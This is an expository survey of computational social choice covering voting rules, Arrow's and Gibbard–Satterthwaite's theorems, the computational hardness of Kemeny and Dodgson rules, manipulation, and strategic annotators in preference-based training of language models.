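# Computational social choice and AI: voting, judgement aggregation and distortion

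## Voting rules and what they take from voters

Social choice theory studies how a group turns its members' differing preferences or judgements into one decision. Computational social choice uses the tools of computer science to study this problem and also applies the theory to decisions made inside computer systems. Voting is the oldest subject in social choice theory. *Handbook of Computational Social Choice* (Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues, 2016) recounts a vote on the fate of some prisoners, which the Roman senator Pliny the Younger described in AD 105. Acquittal would have won a three-way vote, because it had more supporters than either banishment or death, though not a majority. But a senator who favoured harsh punishment withdrew the motion for death, its supporters moved to banishment, and banishment won.

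The general mathematical theory of social choice dates from around 1950. The computational branch formed in the early 2000s, and the organisers of a 2006 workshop in Amsterdam first used its present name for a research area. Social choice bears on AI because developers train language models on people's comparisons of the models' answers, and people disagree. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that anyone who fits one score per answer to conflicting comparisons is aggregating preferences, even if they think of it as statistics.

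### Ballots, profiles and rules

A vote needs n voters and a set of m alternatives, which may be candidates, policies or a model's possible answers to a prompt. In most of the theory, each voter's ballot ranks the alternatives from best to worst without ties, so "ABC" means A first, B second and C last. The full collection of ballots is called the profile. A voting rule is a function that takes any profile and returns a winning alternative, or several if there is a tie. A randomised rule returns a lottery over alternatives instead. Most rules ignore who cast which ballot, so the result depends only on how many voters gave each ranking.

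Ordinal information, such as a ranking, shows which of two alternatives a voter prefers. Cardinal information also shows by how much. A voter who finds A and B nearly equal and loathes C submits the same ballot, ABC, as one who adores A and cares little about the other two. Grades and scores record some of that difference, but adding them up assumes that one voter's 7 means the same as another's.

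Plurality is the most familiar rule, and it uses the least of each voter's ranking, only the first place. The alternative with the most first places wins. Instant runoff, also known as ranked-choice voting or the Hare rule, works in rounds. If an alternative holds more than half of the first places, it wins. Otherwise, the alternative with the fewest first places drops out, each of its ballots passes to the next remaining alternative on that ballot, and the count starts again.

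Under the Borda rule, named after the eighteenth-century French engineer Jean-Charles de Borda, each voter gives an alternative one point for every alternative they rank below it. With three alternatives, a voter's first choice gets 2 points, the second gets 1 and the last gets 0. An alternative's total over all voters, its Borda score, equals the number of votes it would receive in separate two-way contests against each of the others.

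Borda's contemporary the Marquis de Condorcet cared about who wins those contests. A Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote, and a Condorcet loser is one that loses to every other. Copeland's rule ranks alternatives by head-to-head wins minus losses and ignores the size of each victory. It always elects a Condorcet winner when there is one, because every other alternative has at least one loss. The other three rules can fail to elect one even when it exists.

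### Nine voters, three winners

Take nine voters: four rank ABC, three rank CBA and two rank BCA.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First places | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| First places once B drops out | 4 | – | 5 |
| Borda score | 8 | 11 | 8 |
| Head-to-head wins minus losses | −2 | 2 | 0 |

Plurality elects A with four first places. Under instant runoff, no candidate has the five first places needed to win, so B is eliminated with two. Both of B's ballots pass to C, who beats A by 5 to 4. The Borda rule elects B with 11 points: 4 from the ABC voters and 3 from the CBA voters, who all rank B second, and 4 from the two voters who rank B first. B is also the Condorcet winner, beating A by 5 to 4 and C by 6 to 3, so Copeland's rule elects B as well.

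Plurality does badly here. Five of the nine voters put A last, and A loses both of its head-to-head contests. Instant runoff avoids A but throws out B in the first round, because it looks only at first places and B is mostly a second choice. The rule has an odder defect too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives a 17-voter example in which six voters rank ABC, five CAB, four BCA and two BAC. C drops out and A wins by 11 to 6. Now let the two BAC voters move A up to first place. B drops out instead, its four ballots go to C, and C beats A by 9 to 8. Extra support has cost A the election. (The encyclopedia uses the example against a runoff between the top two, which with three alternatives is the same procedure.)

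The ballots in the nine-voter election don't show that B was the right answer or that the other rules missed it, if the right answer is the alternative with the highest welfare, meaning the sum of the voters' utilities. Suppose every voter values a favourite at 10 and a last choice at 0. If everyone values the middle alternative at 9, the totals are 40 for A, 83 for B and 48 for C, so B is best. If everyone values it at 1, the totals are 40, 27 and 32, and A is best. If the two BCA voters value it at 9 and everyone else values it at 1, C is best with 48. These utilities are invented, but all three sets are consistent with the same nine ballots, so no rule that uses only the ballots can distinguish between them.

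### Borda against Condorcet

Condorcet's and Borda's rules both chose B in the example above, but they can disagree, and scholars have not settled which to follow when they do. Condorcet constructed an 81-voter example against Borda's rule: 30 voters rank ABC, 1 ACB, 29 BAC, 10 BCA, 10 CAB and 1 CBA. A beats B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21, so A is the Condorcet winner. But B wins under Borda's rule, with 109 points to A's 101 and C's 33. A has 31 first places and 39 seconds, B has 39 firsts and 31 seconds, and both have 11 thirds, so changing the points for each place can put A ahead of B only if a second place earns more than a first.

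The mathematician Donald Saari argued that the same example favours B, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. The 81 voters include ten each of ABC, BCA and CAB, and one each of ACB, CBA and BAC. In each of these blocks every alternative comes first, second and third equally often, so Saari treats the block as a tie and sets it aside. That leaves 20 voters for ABC and 28 for BAC, so B is ahead. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki later proved that no rule that always elects the Condorcet winner can ignore such blocks in every profile.

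The argument is good but not conclusive. In the larger block, 20 of the 30 voters prefer A to B. The block is balanced only when all three alternatives are considered together, and someone who doesn't regard C as a contender has a fair reason to count those 20 preferences. Which rule looks better depends on whether one thinks C's position is evidence about A and B, a question that is also central to Arrow's theorem.

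### Cycles and maximal lotteries

Condorcet himself found a difficulty with his approach, which is that there may be no Condorcet winner. Suppose four voters rank ABC, three rank BCA and two rank CAB. A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4. Each voter's ranking is coherent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever alternative the group picks, a majority prefers another.

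Copeland's rule produces a three-way tie here, since each alternative has one win and one loss. The Borda rule ties A and B at 10 points, with C on 7. Plurality and instant runoff both elect A, although five voters prefer C to A. Cycles are not common in practice. Pooled results from 37 studies of 265 real elections show 25 cycles, or 9.4 percent, and very few of the known cases come from large electorates. However, the frequency depends heavily on the number of alternatives, so this figure cannot be applied to a contest among hundreds of possible texts.

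One solution is to randomise, using a maximal lottery. The French mathematician Germain Kreweras proposed these lotteries in 1965, and Peter Fishburn, an American social choice theorist, worked out many of their properties in 1984. They come from a game in which two players each name an alternative without seeing the other's choice. The player whose alternative wins the head-to-head vote collects the margin from the other, and if both name the same alternative nobody pays. The game is zero-sum and treats both players alike, so von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees each of them a randomised strategy with an expected loss of zero or less, whatever the opponent does. Such a strategy is a maximal lottery. Formally, let m(x, y) be the number of voters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. A lottery p is maximal if, for every alternative y, the sum over x of p(x) · m(x, y) is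 at least zero.

In the cycle the margins are 3 for A over B, 5 for B over C and 1 for C over A. The maximal lottery picks A with probability 5/9, B with 1/9 and C with 3/9. To check it, play the lottery against each alternative in turn:

- Against A: B loses by 3 and C wins by 1, so the expected margin is (1/9)(−3) + (3/9)(1) = 0.
- Against B: A wins by 3 and C loses by 5, which gives (5/9)(3) + (3/9)(−5) = 0.
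- Against C: A loses by 1 and B wins by 5, which gives (5/9)(−1) + (1/9)(5) = 0.

No opponent gains on average, and the solution is unique. The three conditions are p(C) ≥ 3p(B), 3p(A) ≥ 5p(C) and 5p(B) ≥ p(A). Together they give p(A) ≤ 5p(B) ≤ (5/3)p(C) ≤ p(A), so each must hold with equality, which fixes p(A), p(B) and p(C) in the proportions 5 to 1 to 3.

When a Condorcet winner exists, the maximal lottery gives it probability 1, so the rule randomises only where majorities conflict or, sometimes, where head-to-head votes tie exactly. In a three-way cycle, each alternative's probability is proportional to the margin in the contest between the other two. This is why C wins one time in three despite having the fewest first places and the lowest Borda score. Many people would object to choosing a mayor this way, but the objection has less force for a language model, which already draws its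 answers from a probability distribution.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, that these problems are general and that a cleverer rule would not escape them all. His theorem concerns procedures that turn the voters' rankings into a ranking for the whole group, and it combines five requirements.

Unrestricted domain means that the procedure must work for every profile of coherent rankings. Social ordering means that its output must be a ranking, which may contain ties but not cycles. The weak Pareto condition means that if every voter puts A above B, the group must too. Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that the group's ordering of A and B may depend only on how each voter orders A and B, so moving C in someone's ranking cannot change it. Non-dictatorship means that no single voter's strict preferences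 always determine the group's. Arrow's theorem is that no procedure meets all five conditions when there are three or more alternatives and finitely many voters.

Brandt and colleagues give a short proof. A set of voters is decisive if the group must rank x above y whenever everyone in the set does. By the Pareto condition, the set of all voters is decisive. The proof then derives smaller decisive sets from it.

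Any decisive set of two or more voters can be split into two parts. Suppose the first part ranks ABC, the second BCA, and everyone outside the set CAB, which is Condorcet's cycle again. Everyone in the decisive set prefers B to C, so the group ranks B above C. If the group also ranks A above C, it agrees with the first part against everyone else. If it does not, it ranks C at least level with A, and therefore B above A, which agrees with the second part against everyone else. Either way, one part prevails alone on one pair of alternatives. By independence, it will prevail on that pair whenever every voter ranks the two alternatives as they do here, wherever they place the third.

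The Pareto condition and the transitivity of the group ranking extend this power to every pair of alternatives, however the other voters rank them. Suppose the part prevails on x over y, and take two more alternatives, w and z. Let its members rank w, x, y, z in that order, while everyone else puts y above x, w above x and y above z. The group then ranks w above x and y above z by the Pareto condition, and x above y because the part prevails on that pair, so by transitivity it ranks w above z. The other voters could have ranked w and z either way, so the part is decisive on this pair too. The same reasoning covers every pair, and the splitting can go on until one voter is left, who is a dictator.

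Simple majority voting meets every condition except social ordering, because it can produce cycles. The Borda rule always yields a ranking, respects unanimity and has no dictator, but it violates independence. In the first nine-voter election, A and C tie at 8 points. If the three CBA voters switch to BCA, C falls to 5 points and A ranks above it. If instead the four ABC voters switch from their original ballots to BAC, A falls to 4 points and C ranks above it. Both changes move only B, and in both cases four voters still prefer A to C and five still prefer C to A.

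Maskin (2024), in *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, calls Arrow's independence condition unjustifiably strong. He argues that replacing it with a modified version removes the impossibility, even when Kenneth May's axioms for majority rule and a weak consistency condition are also required. His view has some merit, because a voter who ranks B between A and C may see a wider gap between A and C than a voter who ranks them next to each other. Arrow's condition forbids using this evidence. But the evidence is weak, and it depends on which other alternatives are on the ballot, so anyone who can add alternatives can manufacture it.

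### What the theorem leaves open

Arrow's theorem covers only procedures that take rankings as input, so it does not apply to cardinal ballots. Suppose voters grade each alternative from 0 to 4 and the group ranks alternatives by average grade. The order of A and B then depends only on the grades of A and B, unanimous preferences prevail, and no voter is a dictator. But the order is independent of other alternatives only if voters keep to a fixed scale. A voter who always gives the best available option a 4 and the worst a 0 will regrade the others when either of those is removed, which can change the group's order of the remaining options. Different rules can also still choose different winners from the same grades. In a five-voter example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, A has the highest average grade, B has the highest median grade, and C would beat both in head-to-head votes.

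The theorem also assumes that voters can have any profile of rankings. Suppose instead that the alternatives lie on a line, as tax rates do, and that voters' preferences are single-peaked, meaning each voter has an ideal point and likes alternatives less the further they lie from it in either direction. Duncan Black showed that with an odd number of such voters, majority voting never cycles and the median voter's favourite is the Condorcet winner. The first nine-voter election fits this pattern with B in the middle, since nobody ranks B last, and B is the favourite of the fifth voter from either end, who is the median. In the cyclic election every alternative is somebody's last choice, so none can be in the middle. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, makes the same point about the simplest cycle, which has one voter for each ranking. Preferences over one quantity may well be single-peaked,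 but there is no obvious line along which to arrange answers to a moral question.

Arrow's theorem is about complete group rankings, but many votes need only a winner, and a rule that only picks winners does not have to rank the losers coherently. Copeland's rule, when used only to pick winners, treats all voters alike, never elects an alternative if everyone prefers the same other one to it, and elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. However, it can produce ties, as in the cycle above. Stronger demands lead to another impossibility result, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. It shows that a rule that always names a single winner, and under which at least three alternatives can win, is either a dictatorship or sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting their preferences.

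Classical theory judged voting rules mostly by conditions like Arrow's. Researchers in computational social choice also ask whether the winner can be computed in reasonable time, which is in doubt for some attractive rules, and how hard it is for a voter to work out a false ballot that would get them a better result. In the late 1980s John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick showed that computational difficulty can make a rule impractical but can also make it harder to manipulate. A third question is how much worse than the best outcome a rule's choice can be. With the invented utilities that put every middle choice at 1, the Borda rule elects B, worth 27, when A is worth 40, a ratio of about 1.5. A rule's distortion is the largest such ratio over all preference profiles and all utilities consistent with them.

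## How hard it is to compute a winner

Winner determination means working out from the ballots which alternative a rule elects. Computer scientists judge its difficulty by how fast the number of steps grows with the number of voters and alternatives. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. Doubling the input then multiplies that limit by four or eight, which a faster computer can handle. If the work doubles with every extra alternative, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more alternatives in the same time.

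Most of the rules described so far are easy to compute. Plurality requires reading each ballot once, and the Borda rule requires one addition for each place on each ballot. Instant runoff goes through the ballots at most m − 1 times, given a fixed way to break ties. Copeland's rule requires every head-to-head count. Ten alternatives form 45 pairs, so 1,000 ballots require 45,000 comparisons, which a computer can make almost instantly.

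General algorithms can find a maximal lottery in polynomial time, even though there are infinitely many lotteries to choose from, because its definition is a linear programme. This is the problem of finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. Here the unknowns are the m probabilities, which must be at least zero and add up to 1, and the definition adds one inequality for each alternative. Checking a proposed lottery is easier still, because it takes one sum for each alternative, like the three sums for the cycle of four ABC, three BCA and two CAB voters.

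### The Kemeny rule

In 1959, the American mathematician John Kemeny proposed a different way to resolve cycles. The Kemeny rule gives a ranking one point each time a voter orders a pair of alternatives the same way as the ranking does. It picks the ranking with the most points, and the alternative at the top wins. In the cycle, nine voters each order three pairs, so a ranking could score at most 27.

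| Ranking | A against B | B against C | A against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 6 | 7 | 4 | 17 |
| BCA | 3 | 7 | 5 | 15 |
| BAC | 3 | 7 | 4 | 14 |
| CAB | 6 | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| ACB | 6 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| CBA | 3 | 2 | 5 | 10 |

ABC scores highest, so A wins. This ranking goes against the majority for C over A, which has a margin of only 1, and agrees with the two larger majorities. In general, suppose we draw an arrow from x to y whenever a majority prefers x to y, and label it with the margin. The Kemeny rule removes all cycles by reversing the set of arrows with the smallest total margin.

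Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978 that Kemeny's rule is the only ranking rule with three properties: it treats alternatives alike, it never puts y directly above x when a majority prefers x to y, and if two groups of voters counted separately produce the same ranking, so does the combined count.

Three alternatives have six possible rankings, but ten have 3,628,800 and twenty have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. A computer that scored a billion rankings per second would take 77 years to score all the rankings of twenty. Removing the last alternative from the best ranking of a set leaves the best ranking of the others. An algorithm can therefore avoid scoring every ranking by finding the best ranking of every pair, then of every set of three, and so on, reusing the earlier answers. Twenty alternatives have 1,048,576 subsets, which a computer can process quickly. But each extra alternative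 doubles the number of subsets, and sixty alternatives have more than 10¹⁸.

### NP-hardness

A problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, however long the proof takes to find. One such problem is whether any ranking scores at least a given number of points. In the cycle, the ranking ABC proves that the answer for 17 points is "yes", since anyone can add up its score. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has one, but nobody has proved this.

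Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) proved the first hardness results for voting in *Voting schemes for which it can be difficult to tell who won*. They showed that the Kemeny rule is NP-hard to compute when the number of voters is unlimited. They also proposed "impracticality theorems", according to which any fair voting scheme must sometimes require excessive computation. This holds if fairness means Young and Levenglick's three properties, because only the Kemeny rule satisfies them. Copeland's rule is a counterexample under a weaker definition of fairness, since it is easy to compute, treats all voters alike and all alternatives alike, and elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

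Finding a Kemeny ranking is easy with two voters. Either voter's ballot is a best ranking, because any ranking contradicts exactly one voter on each pair of candidates they order differently. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proved in 2001 that the problem is NP-hard with four voters, or any larger even number, and asked whether it is also hard with three. The question stayed open for 25 years, until *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (Peters, 2026) proved that it is. *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (Madarasi, 2026) proved the same result independently. The Kemeny rule is therefore hard for every fixed number of voters of three or more.

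Peters's proof is a reduction, a way of turning one problem into another. It starts from Max Cut, the problem of dividing a network's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Computer scientists have known since the 1970s that this is NP-complete. Peters turns the network into an election with three voters. Each node becomes six blocks of alternatives, and exactly two orders of these blocks disagree least with the three ballots, one for each group the node could join. Each link becomes two more alternatives, which add less disagreement to the ranking if the link's two nodes are in different groups. The best ranking therefore encodes the best division, so anyone who could find that ranking quickly could also solve Max Cut quickly.

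OpenAI's model GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found this reduction in about four hours, building on its earlier one for five voters. Peters simplified it with the help of AI models and had its correctness formalised in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. That check and Madarasi's separate proof leave little room to doubt the result.

### Dodgson's rule

Charles Dodgson, the Oxford mathematics tutor who wrote as Lewis Carroll, described another response to cycles in an 1876 pamphlet. Dodgson's rule elects the alternative closest to being a Condorcet winner, which is the one with the lowest Dodgson score. An alternative's Dodgson score is the smallest number of swaps of adjacent alternatives on the ballots needed to make it a Condorcet winner.

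In the cycle, A loses only to C, by 4 to 5. If one BCA voter swaps C and A, A beats C by 5 to 4, so A's score is 1. B needs two more votes against A, which two ABC voters can supply with one swap each, so B's score is 2. C needs three more votes against B, which the three BCA voters can supply with one swap each, so C's score is 3. A has the lowest score and wins again.

The search is much harder with many alternatives, because moving an alternative up several places on one ballot may gain it votes against several rivals at once. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to tell whether a given alternative has won. On Georgia Tech's *Voting and social choice* page, Bartholdi points out the paradox that a winner's term might expire before anyone could establish who had won.

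*Exact Analysis of Dodgson Elections* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 1997) determined exactly how hard the problem is, using a class called parallel access to NP. This class contains the problems that could be solved efficiently with a machine that instantly answers any yes-or-no question in NP, provided the user submits all the questions together, before seeing any answers. For Dodgson's rule, the questions about each alternative are whether one swap would be enough, whether two would, and so on. In the cycle, no alternative could need more than 18 swaps, since lifting one to the top of all nine ballots takes at most two swaps per ballot. Asking 18 questions about each of the three alternatives, or 54 in total, therefore settles the election. The paper proved that Dodgson's winner problem is as hard as any problem in this class. Edith Hemaspaandra and others later proved the same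 for the Kemeny winner.

The extra difficulty is that A wins only if no rival has a lower score. A sequence of swaps proves that A's score is at most 1, but there is no obvious short proof that a rival's score cannot be lower.

### What hardness means in practice

NP-hardness is about the worst case. It implies that no polynomial-time algorithm solves every election, if the usual belief about NP is right, but it does not make any particular election hard. The elections in the proofs can also be very strange. In Peters's construction, a network of just ten nodes turns into an election with more than 878 million alternatives. (He chose large blocks to keep the proof simple, so much smaller hard elections may well exist.)

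Agreement among voters makes a Kemeny ranking easier to compute. Suppose more than two thirds of voters prefer A to B, and more than two thirds prefer B to C. Then more than one third hold both preferences and therefore prefer A to C, so fewer than two thirds can prefer C to A. If every pairwise majority exceeds two thirds, A must then beat C, so there are no cycles and the majority preferences form the only Kemeny ranking. Madarasi shows that the problem can be hard when every majority is exactly two thirds. In *Experiments with Kemeny Ranking*, Ali and Meila compared 104 algorithms and combinations of them. They found that practical problems fall into three groups, with strong, weak or no consensus. They recommend different methods for each group and give a fast test to tell which group a problem belongs to.

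Exact methods exploit the same structure. The standard one is integer programming, a linear programme whose unknowns must be whole numbers. For the Kemeny rule, each unknown represents a pair of alternatives x and y and equals 1 if x is ranked above y and 0 otherwise, and further constraints forbid cycles. Phung and Hamel (2025), in *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules*, first run quick tests that prove how some pairs must be ordered. In their example with eight alternatives and four voters, the tests settle 24 of the 28 pairs, and the best rankings differ on the other four. Another step splits the alternatives into blocks when every member of one block beats every member of the next, so that a solver can treat each block separately. Phung and Hamel report that the combination can solve problems with up to a thousand alternatives, though not necessarily all problems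 of that size.

Other algorithms are fast whenever some parameter is small, even if the rest of the input is large. With ten alternatives, the subset method above is quick even for millions of voters, because it uses only the pairwise totals. Dodgson scores are also manageable with few alternatives, since officials can group identical ballots and solve an integer programme whose number of unknowns depends only on the number of alternatives. Having few voters does not help in the same way for the Kemeny rule, so three judges ranking thousands of items can pose a harder problem than a city choosing among six candidates for mayor.

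*Dodgson's Rule and Young's Rule*, by Caragiannis, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, also describes a very simple algorithm for Dodgson's rule. To score an alternative, the algorithm goes through the ballots once and moves the alternative up one place wherever it still needs votes against the one directly above it. If this makes the alternative a Condorcet winner, the number of swaps is certainly its true score, because every swap gained a needed vote. Otherwise the algorithm reports that the score is uncertain. With ten alternatives and 10,000 voters whose ballots are random, fewer than 0.07 percent of elections leave any alternative's score uncertain. But real ballots aren't random, and an unpopular alternative may have to climb several places on many of them.

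### Approximation

An approximation algorithm finds an answer that may not be the best but is provably close to it. For the Kemeny rule, closeness is usually measured by the number of pairwise votes that a ranking contradicts. One method uses Spearman's footrule, which adds up how many places each alternative moves between two rankings. This distance is at least the number of pairs on which the rankings disagree, and at most twice that number. The ranking with the smallest total footrule distance to the ballots therefore contradicts at most twice as many pairwise votes as the Kemeny ranking, and a computer can find it in polynomial time. *Efficient Dynamic Rank Aggregation* (2025) gives this guarantee for the footrule method and a weaker one, a factor of five, for a method close to Borda's.

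A factor-of-two guarantee is very weak here. In the cycle, the best ranking, ABC, contradicts 10 votes, so the guarantee allows any ranking that contradicts up to 20. Even the exact reverse, CBA, contradicts only 17. In the hard three-voter elections of Peters and Madarasi, the voters split two to one on every pair. Any ranking contradicts one or two voters on each pair, so every ranking is within a factor of two of the best.

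Some algorithms do much better than their guarantees. In the experiments in *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (2026), Copeland's rule tended to produce rankings closer to the Kemeny optimum than the factor-five method did. The Kemeny rule also has an approximation scheme, a family of polynomial-time algorithms that can get within any chosen percentage of the optimum. Its running time is impractical, and even a small error can change who comes first, as in the cycle, where the second-best ranking elects B.

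The same problem affects Dodgson's rule. Caragiannis and colleagues describe an algorithm that, with ten alternatives, overestimates scores by a factor of at most about 2.8. But they point out that if the true scores are 10, 11 and 12, an algorithm that is never off by more than a factor of two could report 18, 16 and 14 and elect the worst of the three. Any such approximation still elects a Condorcet winner, because a Condorcet winner's score is zero and stays zero when multiplied. Under Dodgson's rule, as under instant runoff, extra support can make a winner lose. One approximation that at most doubles the scores avoids this.

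### Hard rules in public elections

One objection to using such rules in public, suggested by Bartholdi and colleagues' results, is that voters should not have to accept a result that nobody can compute or check. Zack Fitzsimmons and Edith Hemaspaandra proved in *Kemeny Consensus Complexity* (2021) that even checking whether a given ranking is a Kemeny ranking is coNP-complete. Problems in coNP have short proofs for "no" answers, so a losing candidate who finds a better ranking can publish it, and anyone can confirm that the official result was wrong. If the official result is right, however, there may be no short proof of that.

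NP-hardness is not a practical obstacle to using the Kemeny and Dodgson rules in most public elections. With ten candidates, a laptop can score every ranking, and any newspaper with the ballots can repeat the count. If there is a Condorcet winner, both rules elect it, and the head-to-head totals prove it. If there is none, it is often enough to solve a small part of the problem. Suppose three of fifty alternatives form a cycle and each of them beats the other 47. The Kemeny winner must be one of the three, and comparing the six possible rankings of those three identifies it. Voters at a public count could fairly complain that they cannot follow a large Kemeny calculation by hand, but this lack of transparency has little to do with NP-hardness.

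The objection is much stronger for a vote on hundreds of proposals with many narrow majorities. A solver may not finish, and the organisers would then have to use the best ranking found by some deadline. That would favour the group with the most computing power, since it could search only for better rankings that put its own proposal first. The organisers could avoid this by naming an approximation algorithm before the vote, but then that algorithm is the voting rule, and they should defend it on its own merits. Copeland's rule and maximal lotteries are obvious alternatives, because anyone with the pairwise totals can check their results in polynomial time.

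## Strategic voting and strategic feedback

A correctly computed result can still be bad if voters misreport their preferences. A voting rule is strategyproof if no voter can gain by misreporting, whatever ballots the others cast. The Borda rule is not strategyproof. In an example with three voters and four alternatives, a first place earns 3 points and a last place none. The first voter's true ranking is ABCD, and the other two both rank BACD.

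| Borda scores | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three voters are honest | 7 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| The first voter reports ACDB | 7 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| The other two also report BCDA | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

Suppose three voters rank four options under the Borda rule, which gives an option three points for first place, two for second, one for third and none for last. The first voter's honest ranking is A, B, C, D, and the other two voters' is B, A, C, D. With honest ballots, B beats A by 8 points to 7. If the first voter moves B to the bottom, B drops to 6 points and A wins, although two of the three voters rank B first. This tactic, known as burying, works because the Borda rule violates Arrow's independence condition, so the result between A and B can depend on where voters place C and D. If the other two voters respond by moving A to the bottom, B ties with C, which all three voters like less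 than either A or B.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently, in 1973 and 1975, that the problem is not peculiar to Borda. Their theorem has four premises:

- Voters submit rankings, and any ranking is allowed.
- The rule always names exactly one winner, without using chance.
- At least three alternatives can win, each under some profile.
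- The rule is strategyproof.

The only rules that satisfy all four are dictatorships, in which one fixed voter always gets their favourite among the alternatives that can win.

Dropping one of the theorem's premises can make other rules strategyproof. With two alternatives, majority rule is strategyproof, since a vote for the one you like less can only help it. Choosing the median is also strategyproof when preferences are single-peaked. Suppose five voters want tax rates of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent, and the rule picks the median, 30. The voter who wants 40 cannot raise the result by claiming to want 90, because the median stays at 30, and claiming to want 25 would lower it. Replacing rankings with grades does not avoid the problem, because Gibbard's version of the theorem covers every kind of ballot. If there are three or more possible outcomes and no dictator, some voter's best ballot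 will sometimes depend on what the others do.

Using chance helps only a little. In 1977 Gibbard considered randomised rules under which no misreport can raise a voter's expected utility, whatever utilities lie behind their ranking. He proved that any such rule is a lottery over rules that either depend on one voter's ballot alone or allow only two alternatives to win. If there are at least three alternatives, and the rule must never elect an alternative when every voter prefers the same other alternative to it, the only such rule is random dictatorship, which draws one voter at random and elects that voter's favourite. Maximal lotteries meet this condition but are not random dictatorships, so voters can sometimes gain by misreporting under them.

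Voters can't gain by lying under random dictatorship, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then its first choice wins. But the rule ignores everything below first place. In the election with four ABC, three CBA and two BCA voters, it elects A with probability 4/9, C with 3/9 and B with only 2/9, although B is both the Borda and the Condorcet winner. With the invented utilities that put every middle choice at 9, B has a total utility of 83, while random dictatorship averages about 52. The rule does better when outcomes are measured by the voters' total distance from the winner, where its expected total is always less than three times the minimum.

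### Computational hardness as a defence

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick suggested another defence in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (1989). Even if every reasonable rule sometimes rewards a false ballot, finding that ballot might be too hard to be worthwhile.

Under many common voting rules, including Borda, it is computationally easy for a single voter to find a strategic ballot that elects a chosen alternative, if one exists. The voter ranks that alternative first, then fills each lower place with any remaining alternative that can take the points without overtaking it. If no remaining alternative fits, no ballot will work. For example, in a Borda election with three voters and four alternatives, the other two ballots might give A 4 points, B 6, C 2 and D 0. The third voter can raise A to 7 by ranking it first. Ranking B second would raise B to 8, so the voter puts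 C second, D third and B last.

But they also proved that manipulation is NP-hard for a version of Copeland's rule that breaks ties by adding the Copeland scores of the alternatives each contender has beaten. In 1991 Bartholdi and James Orlin proved the same for instant runoff. Under that rule, a voter may need to keep a weak alternative in the race so that it eliminates a dangerous rival, and each change to the order of elimination affects all later rounds.

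Manipulating the Borda rule becomes NP-hard when two voters work together. Jessica Davies and colleagues, and separately Nadja Betzler, Rolf Niedermeier and Gerhard Woeginger, proved this in 2011. The two manipulators know how many more points each rival can receive without overtaking their candidate, but each manipulator must assign each score exactly once. It is NP-hard to find two such ballots that together keep every rival within its limit.

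Like the results on computing winners, these results are about the worst case. Under instant runoff with five candidates, a voter has only 120 possible ballots and can try them all with a computer. In their paper proving the Borda problem hard, Davies and colleagues also gave simple methods that found the smallest successful group of manipulators in almost all of their randomly generated elections.

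A more general reply concerns random profiles, in which every voter's ranking is drawn at random. Suppose one randomly chosen voter then switches to another random ranking. In 2008 Ehud Friedgut, Gil Kalai and Noam Nisan proved that, with three alternatives, this switch benefits the voter with a probability that falls no faster than polynomially in the number of voters, provided the rule treats the alternatives alike and is not close to a dictatorship. Three alternatives have only six rankings, so computational hardness could not have prevented manipulation in that case, but Elchanan Mossel and Miklós Rácz later extended the result to any larger number of alternatives and to rules that favour some alternatives over others.

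The guaranteed probability can still be tiny, and real ballots are not random, so these theorems do not show that voters can often manipulate real elections. They do show that no reasonable voting rule can make opportunities for manipulation as rare as lucky guesses of a cryptographic key. In a large election, voters' ignorance of each other's ballots is probably a better protection than computational hardness, because all the methods above assume that the manipulators know how everyone else will vote.

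### What an annotator could gain

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare a language model's answers. Developers fit a reward model, a function that scores answers, to these comparisons and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. An annotator who cares how the language model behaves may therefore have a reason to choose strategically, much as a voter may.

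In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) give an example in which two annotators judge answers on two features. The first annotator cares only about the first feature and the second only about the second. Answer a has half a unit of each feature, and answer b has three quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. A method that estimates each annotator's utilities and maximises their sum picks a, which gives both annotators 1/2. If the first annotator compares answers as if they disliked the second feature as much as they like the first, their apparent utility for a falls to zero. The estimated totals are then 1/2 for a and 3/4 for b, so the method picks b. The first annotator's true utility rises from 1/2 to 3/4, the second's falls to zero, and total welfare falls from 1 to 3/4.

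In a much more damaging example, one annotator pretends to care strongly about a feature that nobody cares about, and the method drops an excellent answer for one that is worth almost nothing to anyone. This can happen only if the other annotators' preferences are each so weak that all of them together are no stronger than the strongest preference one person can report.

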